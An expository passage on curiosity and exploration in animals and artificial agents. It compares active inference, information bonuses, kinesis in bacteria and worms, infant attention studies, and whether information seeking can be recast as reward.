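The aversion to risk is also less secure than it appears in the table. If the log preferences for the two top arms are +1,000 and −1,000, relative to zero elsewhere, they average to zero, the same as a certain zero at the bottom. The cue and the top arms also give the same information, ln 2 nats. The bottom and the top arms should then tie under the formula for G, as they do for the agent with the bonus. The active inference agent needs another asymmetry to choose the bottom, such as weighting a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

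Da Costa and colleagues accept that rewards can produce the same behaviour. They write that if staying in the middle costs $1 and the bad arm costs $1,001, both reward agents act exactly like the active inference agent. They object on practical grounds that nothing determines whether the penalty should be $1,001 or $1,005, and that such choices can have unexpected effects in a complicated environment.

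They also derive expected free energy from the physical assumption that the state of the environment fully determines what the agent does. This may not give the information term a firmer basis than the definition that Millidge and colleagues criticised, because the derivation uses "preferences" to mean the probabilities of what will happen to the agent given its past. An agent trained entirely on reward could also satisfy the assumption, and they say it would be behaviourally equivalent to an active inference agent. The result offers a way to describe behaviour, but doesn't show that an animal or a robot calculates an information gain.

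### When the bonus fades too fast

Expected free energy adds information to preference whether or not the amount of information matches what the agent stands to lose by remaining ignorant. Kandemir and Çelikok studied this mismatch mathematically. They measured performance by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the world's rules and acts perfectly. The average loss per episode stays constant if regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, but shrinks towards zero if regret grows with the square root of that number.

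A coin illustrates the difficulty. After n flips of a nearly fair coin, the typical error in the agent's estimate of the coin's bias is about 0.5/√n, while the information gain from another flip is about 1/(2n).

| Flips so far | Typical error in the estimated bias | Information gain from the next flip (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

A hundred times as many flips makes the error ten times smaller, but the information gain a hundred times smaller. So an agent that has had bad luck with its best action may still badly underestimate it when the information bonus is already too small to make the agent try it again. Kandemir and Çelikok construct worlds in which this happens with a fixed probability. The agent stops taking the best action, so it never collects the data that would correct its estimate, and its regret grows linearly. Multiplying the bonus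 by a constant only delays the problem.

That result applies to agents that always take the action they rate highest. Active inference agents usually choose with some randomness, so they don't abandon any action completely. But if the amount of randomness is fixed, they keep choosing worse actions at a steady rate, and their regret is linear again.

To correct the bonus, Kandemir and Çelikok use the square root of the information gain, multiplied by the range of future values at stake and a slowly growing factor. For the coin, the square root is about 0.071 after 100 flips and 0.0071 after 10,000, so it now shrinks at the same rate as the error. With this calibrated bonus, regret grows only with the square root of the number of steps, as long as the agent distinguishes all the states that matter.

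This still gives no advantage when the reward is fixed. Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement-learning method that tracks only the uncertainty relevant to the current reward, has a better guarantee because the information-seeking agent spends effort learning facts that don't affect its reward.

Those facts become useful if the goal can change. Kandemir and Çelikok consider an adversary that looks at the agent's data before each episode and then chooses a new goal. Bayes-UCBVI is accurate for any goal fixed in advance, but the adversary can pick a goal for which the data are misleading, and the algorithm's regret then grows almost linearly. A calibrated information bonus doesn't depend on the goal, so it protects the agent against every goal at once, and regret still grows only as a square root.

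Kandemir and Çelikok point out that an agent that sets its own goals from its experience is in the same position as one facing an adversary, and they mention animals whose internal set points adapt. Such an animal therefore has a reason to learn about its surroundings regardless of its present needs. But the advantage is only over methods tied to one reward, and other goal-independent methods in reinforcement learning share it. The proofs also give only worst-case guarantees and don't show how often animals or robots encounter worlds like these.

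### Dark rooms and desires

Critics of predictive theories of the mind have long asked why an animal that wants to avoid surprise doesn't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Schmidhuber's curious agent would leave because it was built to seek improvement in its predictions, and it would soon have nothing left to improve in the room. A theory that starts from avoiding surprise needs another explanation for why the animal leaves.

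A common reply was that animals' models predict food, warmth and company, so a long stay in a dark room would be very surprising. In 2020 Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone objected that a theorist can invent a suitable prediction for anything an animal does. Saying that people give to charity because they predict that they will just replaces the motive that needed explaining with a prediction.

Seth, Millidge, Buckley and Tschantz replied that the objection overlooks curiosity. An agent that minimises expected free energy seeks information, so it has a reason to leave the room or turn on the light.

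The formula supports this reply only if the agent's preferences allow it to leave the dark and there is something left to learn. Suppose the agent can stay in a dark room with no coins or flip a coin in Learnable, and it prefers darkness, heads and tails equally. Staying has an expected free energy of 1.099 and flipping has 0.905, so it leaves. Once it has learned everything outside, the information gain is zero everywhere and it has no reason to stay out. If its model instead gives darkness a probability of 0.9, the expected free energy is 0.105 for staying and about 2.8 for flipping, so it never leaves. The reply also relies on the information term, which Millidge and colleagues showed comes from how expected free energy is defined.

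Philosophers disagree about whether the preferences in such a model are desires. Colin Klein argued in 2018 that the dark-room problem is serious because purely predictive models have trouble accounting for motivation. In his view, the proposed solutions are either empirically inadequate or too hard to compute, and the free energy principle avoids the problem only by becoming a highly idealised model. Andy Clark argued in 2020 that predictive accounts do have room for desire, because predictions can motivate action in the way we ordinarily think desires do.

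The usual way to tell a belief from a desire is to see what happens when it doesn't match the world. A belief should change, whereas a desire moves its owner to change the world. By that test, the preferences in active inference are much closer to desires. Kandemir and Çelikok note that in the standard formulation the agent never updates them in response to what it observes. Tschantz and colleagues write that the bacterium's belief in rising concentrations is objectively false, and that the bacterium can make it true by acting. Clark can say that a prediction is functioning as a desire, but Klein can answer that it does so only because the theorist has exempted it from the rules that govern other predictions.

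Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, accepts much of this. He describes preferences as built into the agent, but says in computer models they work much like a hand-designed reward function. They also act as a survival instinct, because an agent that strays from the conditions it needs to live has high free energy. Borrowing from Schopenhauer, he suggests that intrinsic motivation in general may be a "will to live" that takes a different form in each kind of creature.

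Part of Kiefer's argument is about agents that have no preferences and try only to keep their future actions and states as varied as possible. In simulations, these agents avoid death because the programmer has made it a state in which nothing further happens. Kiefer points out that real death is the breakdown of the boundary between an organism and its surroundings, which increases disorder. Death should therefore attract an agent that seeks only variety, unless its design already keeps it intact and separate from its environment.

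Kiefer considers exploration at least as fundamental to agency as the pursuit of useful outcomes, and not merely a means to them. If we remove the term for preferred outcomes from his equations, expected free energy reduces to information gain alone, as it did for the agent with flat preferences. That agent goes to Learnable without preferring any outcome it could find there, so its approach doesn't depend on a desire, even if Clark is right that preferences are desires. "Will to live" refers to a constraint in the equations, which an agent can satisfy without feeling anything.

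## Staying longer without being drawn

The agents in the last four sections mostly went to Learnable because some number they calculated was higher for that room, whether it stood for reward, information or a preference. An agent can also spend most of its time there without comparing the rooms, if it is slower to leave Learnable than to leave the others.

Suppose a door joins two rooms, A and B. At each step, an agent in A leaves with probability 0.1 and an agent in B leaves with probability 0.4, so an average visit lasts 10 steps in A and 2.5 in B. The agent can only go back and forth, so it enters the two rooms equally often and spends 10 of every 12.5 steps, or 80% of its time, in A. Nothing about A affects what the agent does while it is in B, but someone who looked in at random moments could easily conclude that A attracts it.

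Biologists distinguish taxis, which is movement directed by a stimulus, from kinesis, which is an undirected change in speed or turning. A moth that flies towards a lamp shows taxis. Woodlice show kinesis when they walk more slowly on damp ground, which can make them collect there without heading for it.

### Slow places fill up

The effect of speed has an exact form. *Diffusive transport without detailed balance in motile bacteria* (Cates, 2012) reviews it for bacteria that swim in straight runs and turn at random. Imagine many walkers in a long corridor with closed ends. Each walker turns at random moments, and its speed v depends only on where it is. Let R and L be the densities of walkers heading right and left at some point.

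Once the crowd has settled into a steady pattern, equal numbers must pass any point in each direction, so vR = vL and therefore R = L. Turns change some right-movers into left-movers and some left-movers into right-movers, and because R = L these changes cancel. Nothing then adds to the rightward stream, vR, or takes away from it, so the stream is the same all along the corridor. The total density p is 2R, which gives

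p × v = the same number everywhere

If walkers move at speed 4 in one half of the corridor and speed 1 in the other, 80% of them will be in the slow half, the same split as in the two rooms. Cates compares the bacteria to pedestrians, who accumulate wherever they move slowly, such as in front of an interesting shop window.

Things don't always gather where they move more slowly. Specks of dust jostled by water molecules at a uniform temperature move less freely where the liquid is thicker, but they still end up evenly spread. Walkers and bacteria can gather where they move more slowly because they use their own energy to move.

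Experimenters have tested the prediction on bacteria that need light to swim. Stenhammar (2021), in *An Introduction to Motility-Induced Phase Separation*, reports that the bacteria's density followed the 1/speed rule, except at low speeds, where crowded bacteria got in one another's way. The experimenters made the bacteria form images of the Mona Lisa and Charles Darwin by adjusting the light from place to place.

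Slowing down can even look like attraction between individuals. Stenhammar describes simulated particles that swim more slowly where they are crowded. If a 1% rise in density cuts their speed by more than 1%, a small cluster slows its members, which makes the cluster denser and slows them further. The particles separate into dense and sparse regions although none of them attracts another. The condition for this separation to start has the same form as the condition in a fluid whose molecules attract each other, with the drop in speed taking the place of attraction. An equation that includes attraction can therefore fit a crowd whose members don't attract each other.

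### Turning more often is not enough

The turning rate cancelled out of the derivation, so walkers that turn more often in one place than another, without changing speed, don't accumulate anywhere. Frequent turning keeps some walkers in a place longer, but it sends others back out soon after they enter.

Suppose a narrow room is 10 metres deep, with a door at one end, and walkers move through it at 1 metre per second. A walker that turns only at the back wall is inside for 20 seconds. Walkers that turn often make many visits of a second or two and a few very long ones, but their average visit still lasts 20 seconds.

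Cates points out that this holds only if turning takes no time. The gut bacterium *E. coli* typically swims for about a second and then spends about a tenth of a second turning. If the bacteria turned twice as often in one region, they would be stationary for more of their time there, and their density there would be about 9% higher.

The flatworm *Dendrocoelum lacteum*, a textbook example of kinesis, turns more often in brighter light and ends up spending more time in the dark. Frequent turning in bright places can't by itself keep it in the dark longer, and if turns take time, it should slightly increase the time spent in the light. The flatworm presumably also changes speed, or its turning depends on something besides the local brightness, such as whether the light has just increased.

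Turning does produce accumulation when its rate depends on the direction of travel. *Large deviations at various levels for run-and-tumble processes with space-dependent velocities* (2021) gives the formula for this accumulation when walkers move at a uniform speed. Suppose bacteria swim along a line at 20 micrometres per second, and each reverses 0.9 times a second when heading towards food but 1.1 times a second when heading away. Their density then increases by a factor of 2.7 for every 100 micrometres closer to the food.

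*E. coli* uses this difference to find food. It compares the current food concentration with the concentration a moment ago and delays its next turn if the concentration has risen. It cannot sense which way the food lies, and each new heading is random, but runs towards food last longer, so the bacterium makes progress in that direction. This is approach, and biologists call it chemotaxis even though the bacterium never aims a turn at the food. To classify an animal's movement, an observer therefore needs to know whether its turning depends on its location or its direction of travel.

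### Leaving when the coins have little left to teach

A learning agent can also linger in a room without being drawn to it. Suppose an agent picks one of the three rooms at random and repeatedly flips whichever coin there has the largest expected information gain. When no coin in the room has an expected gain of at least 0.02 nats, it leaves and picks a room at random again. The agent forecasts information only for the coins in its current room, and what a room contains doesn't affect whether the agent picks it.

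The gain from one more flip is again roughly 1/(2n), but n now includes the agent's starting belief, which counts as two observations in Learnable and twenty in Familiar. The approximation falls to 0.02 when n reaches 25, so the agent should flip an evenly balanced Learnable coin about 23 times, or about 230 times in total for ten such coins. The exact gain is slightly smaller for lopsided coins, so the agent stops flipping those sooner.

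| Room | Gain from the first flip (nats) | Flips per coin before leaving | Flips in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 0.193 | 20 to 23 | 200 to 230 |
| Familiar | 0.023 | 3 to 5 | about 33 |
| Noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This agent behaves like the one at the start of the discussion of the three rooms, which spent most of its first hundred steps in Learnable. If it enters Learnable first, it stays there for all hundred steps. If it enters Familiar first, it leaves after about 33 flips and still spends most of the hundred steps in Learnable, as long as it doesn't spend many of them walking. Over its first visit to each room, about 87% of its flips are in Learnable, even though it was equally likely to choose any of the three doors.

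But the effect lasts only until the agent has worked through all the coins, after which it leaves every room immediately. To keep spending most of its time in Learnable, an agent would need a supply of new coins there or some other reason to stay.

### Is the leaving rule a reward in disguise?

The rule contains a value judgement, because an agent that leaves at 0.02 nats treats a gain of 0.03 as worth a flip and a gain of 0.01 as not worth one. An agent that looked only one flip ahead and received a reward equal to each flip's expected gain minus 0.02 would leave every room at the same moment as this one.

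So a defender of reward can reasonably claim that this agent values information while it is in the room. But that doesn't give the agent a reward gradient leading to the room. In the corridor the agent has nothing to compare, and if someone secretly swapped the contents of Learnable and Noise, the agent would choose the same doors as before.

Other cases of lingering don't need a valuation even inside the room. The agent moving between A and B had fixed probabilities of leaving each and learned nothing. The light-powered bacteria slow down in dim places because they have less power there, so it would be odd to say they value the dark.

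A fixed threshold of 0.02 doesn't depend on what is available elsewhere. An animal could instead leave when its rate of gain falls to its average over a whole outing, including walking time. It would need to have learned how good other places usually are, but not where they are. Such an animal should stay longer in each place when the places are farther apart, whereas an animal with a fixed threshold should stay just as long as before.

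### What infants' looking measures

Experiments on curiosity in infants mostly measure dwell time, which is how long an infant looks before stopping. Infants look less and less at a picture that repeats, and look for longer when a new one appears. Psychologists have used this difference for decades to find out what infants can tell apart.

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) used a more exact measure in *The Goldilocks Effect*. They showed seven- and eight-month-old infants a series of animated boxes. Each box had its own toy, and a screen rose and fell repeatedly to show whether the toy was there. After the first reveal, the probability that the toy was present ranged from 0% to 100% across sequences, in steps of 5%. A sequence ended when the infant looked away for more than a second.

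The researchers calculated the surprisal of each event for an ideal learner that kept count of what had happened so far. Infants were most likely to look away at very predictable or very surprising events. They were least likely to look away at events with a surprisal of about 1.25 bits, or a probability of 42%.

The effect in this experiment was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Each unit of squared surprisal, measured in standard deviations from the average, raised the chance of looking away by about 5%. In a second experiment, where toys popped out of three boxes on the screen in turn, the increase was 31%, or 43% when the ideal learner also tracked which toy tended to follow which. The analysis allowed for infants' general tendency to look away as a sequence went on, but not for differences between individual infants.

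These results don't show infants staying wherever they learn most. A very surprising event usually changes an ideal learner's beliefs a lot, as a tail would in Familiar. If infants stayed for the information they had just received, they should have stayed after such events. Kidd and colleagues suggest that an extremely improbable event may be a sign that the sequence is unlearnable, or may take too much effort to encode.

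Poli, Serino and colleagues considered learning more directly in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*. They used an ideal learner to calculate how surprising each stimulus was, how predictable the sequence was overall, and how much progress the learner was making. These properties explained how long infants looked at a stimulus, how long they stayed with a sequence, and how quickly they moved their eyes. Learning progress is the closest of the three to information gain, and its influence on looking fits the leaving rule well.

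The speed of an eye movement doesn't show whether an infant would choose to approach one target over another. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* defines this speed as the time an infant takes to look from a cue to a target once the target appears, and counts it as negative if the infant looks there before the target appears. An infant who looks quickly at the only target available may simply have predicted where it would be.

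In both of Kidd and colleagues' experiments, too, the researchers decided which sequence came next, and infants could only keep watching or stop. The findings are good evidence that what infants are watching affects when they stop, but they don't show whether infants would search for a moderately surprising sequence.

### A worm that has lost its food

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* also lingers. After an experimenter moves it from food to a bare plate, it turns frequently and stays near where it started for about 15 minutes, then turns less and travels farther. Biologists call this area-restricted search, and *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis* notes that it also occurs in protists, insects, birds and mammals, including humans. The plate has no food, so nothing there rewards the worm for staying.

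*Maximally informative foraging by Caenorhabditis elegans* (Calhoun, Chalasani and Sharpee, 2014) explained the search as infotaxis, the rule that guided the odour searcher. The model worm starts with a belief that food is most likely to be close by, but with a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ that there is none in the area. That probability rises with every moment the worm smells no food. The worm heads for the most likely spot, spirals outwards, and leaves in a straight line once it is nearly certain that the food is elsewhere.

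Calhoun and colleagues chose the model's three adjustable numbers to match how far real worms had moved by the end of their local search. With the same numbers, the model correctly predicted how the length of the search varied between worms. It also explained why individual worms seemed to switch abruptly, within a few minutes, from local search to long-distance travel.

They compared this with a simpler account, in which a worm that loses the smell of food turns more until its senses adapt. Slow adaptation could explain the long search but not the abrupt end, and fast adaptation had the opposite problem. The simpler account also predicted that worms from a patch of diluted food would turn less, because they had lost less when they left it. In the experiment, dilution made no difference to the number of turns.

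The starting probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ seems implausible as a worm's belief. If the evidence built up evenly over 15 minutes, each second without a smell would have to raise the odds that the food was elsewhere by 29%. The number looks more like a timer setting. Calhoun and colleagues found that they could reproduce the model's search times with something close to a timer, a single quantity that drifts upwards with some random variation and ends the local search when it reaches a fixed level. They suggest that a circuit of as few as three neurons could implement it.

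They argue that the worm's search still follows information, because the timer has to run at the right speed for how food is usually spread out. That may be why evolution or experience set the timer as it did. But a worm with such a timer isn't forecasting what it will learn from its next move, so the argument now explains why the timer is useful rather than how the worm steers.

Margolis and Gordus (2025), in *A stochastic explanation for observed local-to-global foraging states in Caenorhabditis elegans*, doubt that the worms are making a decision. They reanalysed recordings of 1,631 worms from an earlier study, which had reported that about half the worms made a single sudden switch. They measured how sharply each worm's turning rate changed and found a continuous range, with no gap between worms that switched and worms that didn't.

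In their model, a worm turns at random moments, at an average rate that falls smoothly with the time since it left food:

turns per minute = 1.49 × e^(−0.11t) + 0.19

where t is in minutes. The rate is 1.68 at the start, 0.48 after 15 minutes and 0.25 after half an hour. Margolis and Gordus chose these numbers to fit only the average of all the worms. Yet individual simulated worms often seemed to switch suddenly, because random events bunch together by chance. Some runs looked like switches even when the researchers kept the turning rate constant.

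This model contains no map, no belief about food and no decision, and it reproduced most of the variation between worms. The real worms appeared to switch slightly earlier than the simulated ones. Margolis and Gordus suggest that the real worms may have turned more at first because they kept crossing one another's scent trails.

They also tested a version in which each worm switched from the high turning rate to the low one in a single step, and it fitted the data worse. In that version the switch was equally likely at any moment, so the result counts less against Calhoun and colleagues' model, whose timer makes the switch most likely after a certain amount of searching. Comparing the two models directly on the same 1,631 worms would be more informative.

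The evidence from diluted food has also become less clear. According to Margolis and Gordus, the earlier study found that worms from denser food started with a higher turning rate, as expected if turning depends on a fading memory of food. Calhoun and colleagues had treated the absence of this effect as striking evidence for infotaxis.

If the smooth decline is right, the worm's lingering is kinesis with a memory, because its turning rate depends on how recently it was feeding. Turning rates that depended only on place would not have kept it near its starting point in the long run. A random walker at constant speed spreads out at a rate inversely proportional to its turning rate, so the worm initially spreads out at less than a sixth of the rate it reaches after half an hour. It stays where food was recently without directing any move towards that place. *A stochastic neuronal model predicts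 random search behaviors at multiple spatial scales* likewise treats the worm's search as random runs and turns, a strategy suited to food that an animal can't detect from a distance.

### When curiosity and a simple rule fit equally well

The same difficulty arises for organisms that do approach something. In *Implementation of reinforcement learning in chemical reaction networks*, Tang, Sergeant-Perthuis and Colliaux (2026) studied *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga that swims towards light. They suggest that it turns partly out of curiosity, because its light sensor can't always distinguish a light in front from one behind, and turning would resolve the ambiguity. They also designed a network of chemical reactions that could approximate the information gain, so a cell without neurons could in principle do this.

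Their comparison with 30 recorded swimming paths doesn't test that suggestion, because they set the weight on curiosity to zero when they inferred the alga's reward from the recordings. They did this because either a reward for facing the light or a bonus for information could explain the same turns. The resulting model matched the algae's alignment with the light about as closely as simple rules in which a cell turns more often when heading the wrong way.

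The cells' turning rate was harder to match. The real algae spent 2.7% of their time steps turning, compared with 3.8% for the simplest rule and 50% for the fitted model. Tang and colleagues reduced the model's figure to 1.2% by making its choices less random, but its alignment with the light then fitted the data less well. Their chemical network shows that a cell could seek information, but the recordings give no reason to prefer information-seeking as an explanation over a rule that turns the cell when it is off course.

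### Telling an entry from a stay

An experimenter can distinguish approach from lingering by recording entries and dwell times separately. For the walkers in the corridor, p × v is the same everywhere, so equal numbers cross every point each minute. A slow region therefore becomes more crowded without anyone entering it more often. If an animal enters one region much more often than others with equally accessible entrances, lingering alone can't explain the difference.

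This test needs little data when the preference is strong. The chooser described earlier makes eight of every ten visits to Learnable. An agent that picked among the three rooms at random would make at least eight of ten visits there only about once in 300 sets of ten. The experimenter should count an animal as having left only when it has moved well away from the door. Otherwise an animal that lingers in the doorway will seem to have made many separate choices.

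Making the rooms harder to enter gives another test. Suppose the experimenter fits all three rooms with the same stiff door, and the agents have already visited each room. A lingerer that tries doors at random and sometimes gives up will enter every room less often, but in the same proportions as before. An agent that values what is in Learnable should try harder at that door than at the others. The effort has to come before entry, because requiring effort to remain inside would test the agent's willingness to stay. Experiments in which people and animals give something up to get information use the same principle.

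The experimenter can also move the learnable coins to a different room, which helps to distinguish agents that choose where to go.

| Agent | Rooms it enters before the move | What it does after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Lingerer | all three equally often | enters all three equally often, and stays longest wherever the coins now are |
| Agent with stored values | mostly the room with the learnable coins | keeps going to the old room until its values have changed |
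| Planner that someone tells about the move | mostly the room with the learnable coins | goes to the new room on its next trip |

This test still can't distinguish a forecast of information from a forecast of reward. Its results also depend on what the agent can sense, because an agent that can see the coins from the corridor may go straight to them without having stored or been told anything.

Few experiments so far have this form. The maze study by Fox and colleagues comes close. Its participants passed through each room with a single click, so they couldn't linger, and their small preference for the start door with more unexplored maze behind it was about where to go. An experimenter could test infants by putting a learnable sequence on a left screen and an unlearnable one on a right screen, letting the infant get used to both, and then recording which way the infant turns while both screens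 are still dark. The worms would need a choice between two places that differ in what they could learn there but not in food or smell, which may be difficult to arrange.

Many animals probably enter some regions more often and also stay longer on each visit. An animal that spends eight times as long in one region as in another might enter it twice as often and stay four times as long per visit. Equalising the number of entries would then leave a fourfold difference in total time, and equalising the length of visits would leave a twofold difference.

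## Can information seeking always be rewritten as reward?

Suppose an experimenter has counted entries and stays separately and found that an agent chooses Learnable over the other rooms. Someone could still argue that the agent is seeking reward, because any behaviour maximises some reward. On this view, an information seeker is a reward maximiser under another description.

### The reward that fits everything

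Information seeking can always be rewritten as reward in a trivial sense. For any agent that follows a fixed rule, we can define the reward as 1 when it does what the rule prescribes and 0 otherwise. The agent then earns the maximum reward at every step, whether its rule sends it to Learnable or to Noise. By the same method, we could describe a woodlouse that slows down on damp ground as earning a reward for slowing down.

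This reward can't explain why the agent went to Learnable, because we had to know where it would go before we could write the reward down. It doesn't help with prediction either. If someone swaps the contents of Learnable and Noise, we have to use the agent's rule to work out where it will go next, and once we've done that, we don't need the reward.

Rewriting behavior as reward-seeking explains more when one short description of the reward covers many situations, including ones the observer hasn't seen yet. "One unit for each piece of food" does this for some foraging animals. Whether a similar description works for information seekers depends on what we allow to determine the reward.

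### Rewards on places and rewards on beliefs

The simplest way to try to rewrite information seeking as reward is to assign a fixed reward to each place or action. Suppose an agent can flip either a Learnable coin or a Familiar coin. If it is looking for information, it starts with the Learnable one. If 18 flips of that coin give 17 heads and one tail, the two coins are then equally informative, and one more flip of either makes the other the better choice.

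Fixed payments can't produce this pattern. If the Learnable coin pays more, an agent that knows the payments flips it forever. If the coins pay the same, the agent has no reason to start with the Learnable one. Only the agent's knowledge changed between flips, so the reward has to depend on that knowledge.

Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, describe an agent that has to find out where an object is hidden. It can succeed without seeing the object, by checking every location but one. When it succeeds, it is standing in an empty spot, as it has many times before, and only its belief is different. A reward that depends only on the agent's location and action can't single out that moment. The designer could include the agent's whole history in the state, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly. Araya-López and colleagues instead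 let the reward depend on the agent's belief state, the probabilities it assigns to possible states of the world.

Suppose an object is in one of two boxes, A or B, and an agent earns r_A if the object is in A and r_B if it is in B. At even odds the agent expects (r_A + r_B)/2, which can't be lower than both r_A and r_B. But an agent that wants to know where the object is has to rank both certainties above even odds. The negative entropy of its belief gives that ranking, with 0 for either certainty and −0.693 nats for even odds. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues, 2016) makes the general point that an expected reward on states is linear in the belief, while measures of uncertainty are not.

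Araya-López and colleagues also consider the objection that information is always a means to something else, so a well-defined problem should reward its use. A medical program, for instance, can be rewarded for a correct final diagnosis. Similarly, a payment for guessing the right box would make knowledge valuable, just as the payment for guessing a coin's next flip did.

A suitably chosen ordinary reward can even reproduce entropy exactly. Suppose the agent must state a probability for each box and then receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. It does best by reporting its true belief, and its expected reward is then minus the entropy of that belief.

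This gives the defender of ordinary reward a good answer, as long as the agent can report its beliefs and someone checks them, which nobody does in the three rooms. Araya-López and colleagues reply that designers of surveillance and exploration systems often don't know in advance what the system will find or how anyone should react, so they separate the search from the use of what it finds.

Information seeking can be rewritten as reward if the reward can depend on beliefs. The rewriting isn't trivial, because one formula, a reward equal to the expected information gain of each flip, works unchanged in the original rooms, the swapped rooms and rooms with new coins. According to *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024), a reward for low entropy is a special kind of information gain, measured from a uniform belief, and resembles the expected free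 energy used in active inference.

Rewriting information seeking as reward requires changing what "state" means. Aubret and colleagues describe how reinforcement-learning researchers fit intrinsic reward into the standard formalism by splitting the environment into an external part and a part inside the agent. Reward then depends on the agent's internal state, and the external part affects reward only by changing that state.

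### What the gains add up to

Let H₀ be the agent's uncertainty at the start, H₁ its uncertainty after one step, and so on. If each step pays the fall in uncertainty and there is no discounting, the total after T steps is

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_{T−1} − H_T) = H₀ − H_T

Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping because everything between the first and last terms cancels. The odour searcher on the three-by-three grid started with 1.089 nats of uncertainty, so it has collected exactly 1.089 nats when it finds the source, however many steps the search took.

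Two flips of a Learnable coin show how the steps combine.

| Outcome of two flips | Fall in entropy, first flip (nats) | Fall in entropy, second flip (nats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the same | 0.193 | 0.239 | 0.432 |
| One head and one tail | 0.193 | −0.068 | 0.125 |

A tail after a head earns a negative reward because it leaves the agent less sure of the bias. The average reward for the second flip is still 0.137. If the reward were the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same tail would earn +0.265, since it changes the agent's belief a lot. The two measures have the same average, but only changes in entropy cancel on every run.

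Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues used rewards of this kind in *Active Learning of MDP Models*, for agents that had to learn how their world responds to actions. They could have given the whole reward for improved knowledge at the end, but then a planner would have found no reward until it looked as far as the last step. Splitting the reward across steps leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and the rewards shrink towards zero as the agent runs out of things to learn.

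A place therefore has no lasting value under this reward. Food is rewarding on every visit, but this reward is for a change in knowledge, so any trip that returns the agent to the belief it started with gives zero total reward. Learnable attracts the agent only while the agent expects its knowledge to change there.

The undiscounted version also gives the agent no reason to hurry, since a slow route to the same knowledge earns the same total. With a discount factor γ, the sum becomes

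H₀ − (1 − γ) × (H₁ + γH₂ + γ²H₃ + …)

The agent now pays for every step it spends uncertain, so it does better to learn early.

The cancellation works only if the agent counts increases in uncertainty as well as decreases. Suppose a robot's uncertainty about its position rises by 1 nat each time it moves without looking and falls by 1 nat with each sensor reading. If the reward counts only the decreases, the robot can earn 1 nat per cycle forever by alternating between moving and taking a reading. If the reward also subtracts the uncertainty added by each move, the robot earns nothing over a full cycle.

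Lauri and colleagues define information gain as the expected fall in uncertainty from the observation alone, which leaves this loophole open. They prefer to penalise the uncertainty that remains, because actions can differ in how much uncertainty they add. *Online POMDP Planning via Simplification* (2021) notes that a reward for information gain generally requires the beliefs before and after a step. So anyone who accepts that information seeking has a reward must still specify which change in belief earns it, and different choices produce different behaviour.

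### Objectives for a whole pattern of visits

Some exploring agents have an objective that isn't a sum of rewards for individual steps. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that receive no outside reward and try to spread their time as evenly as possible over the states of their environment. Each agent maximises the entropy of its visit distribution, which is the share of time it spends in each state.

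Suppose an agent spends 70% of its time in the Familiar room, 20% in Noise and 10% in Learnable. The entropy of these shares is 0.802 nats, compared with 1.099 for an even split. If each room gave a fixed reward, the agent would maximize its average reward by spending all its time in the room with the highest reward. If every room gave the same reward, every split would have the same average. So no set of fixed rewards can make the even split better than every other split.

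But at any moment the agent can calculate how much the entropy would rise if it spent slightly more time in a given room. This is the derivative of the entropy with respect to that room's share of the agent's time, −ln(share) − 1. The −1 is the same for every room, so we can drop it and treat −ln(share) as a momentary reward.

| Room | Share of time | Momentary reward | Share after one update | New momentary reward |
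|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Noise | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Learnable | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.19 | 1.66 |

Hazan and colleagues' algorithm finds the best policy for the current rewards, which here is to stay in Learnable, and mixes it into the agent's existing behaviour with a small weight (10% in the table). It then measures the shares again and recalculates the rewards. After one update Noise has the highest reward, so the next policy goes there. Because an unvisited room would otherwise have an infinite reward, the algorithm adds a small constant to each share before taking the logarithm. Hazan and colleagues prove that repeating these steps brings the entropy as close to its maximum as the designer likes, provided the agent can plan well for any reward and estimate its own visits accurately.

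In every round, the agent follows a reward gradient, but the gradient changes direction as the agent's behavior changes. When the split is even, every room gives a reward of 1.10, so there is no gradient. Those final rewards can't explain why the agent keeps to an even split, since any other split would score just as well under them. The objective and the agent's stored mixture of policies explain that.

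An observer may see none of this in a single run. Hazan and colleagues' agent picks one stored policy at random at the start and follows it throughout, so it could walk to one room and stay there as if that room held a reward.

Spreading time evenly isn't the same as seeking information, because this agent would spend a third of its time in Noise. But the example does show that an agent can follow a reward at every stage of its training without maximising any fixed reward overall.

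### Behaviour that no Markov reward singles out

A Markov reward depends only on the present state and action, or on the step from one state to the next. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a designer can always find such a reward for a task. They defined a task in several ways, including as a set of acceptable policies that should all score higher than every other policy.

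"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" shows that some tasks cannot be expressed as a Markov reward. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is, and the state records only the agent's position. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies (always left, always right, always up and always down) better than all the others.

A smaller case shows why. An agent passes through two rooms, each with a left door and a right door. It must use a different door in each room, so left-right and right-left are acceptable. Under a Markov reward, a plan's total is the reward for its choice in the first room plus the reward for its choice in the second. The two acceptable plans together use the same four rewards as left-left and right-right together, so the two pairs have equal totals. The acceptable plans therefore can't both have higher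 totals than the other two.

Memory removes the difficulty, because if the state also records which door the agent used first, the designer can give a reward of 1 for switching. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the limits that Abel and colleagues found as limits on rewards that are Markov with respect to the environment's own states. Similarly, a reward on beliefs works for an information seeker because the agent's belief summarises its earlier flips.

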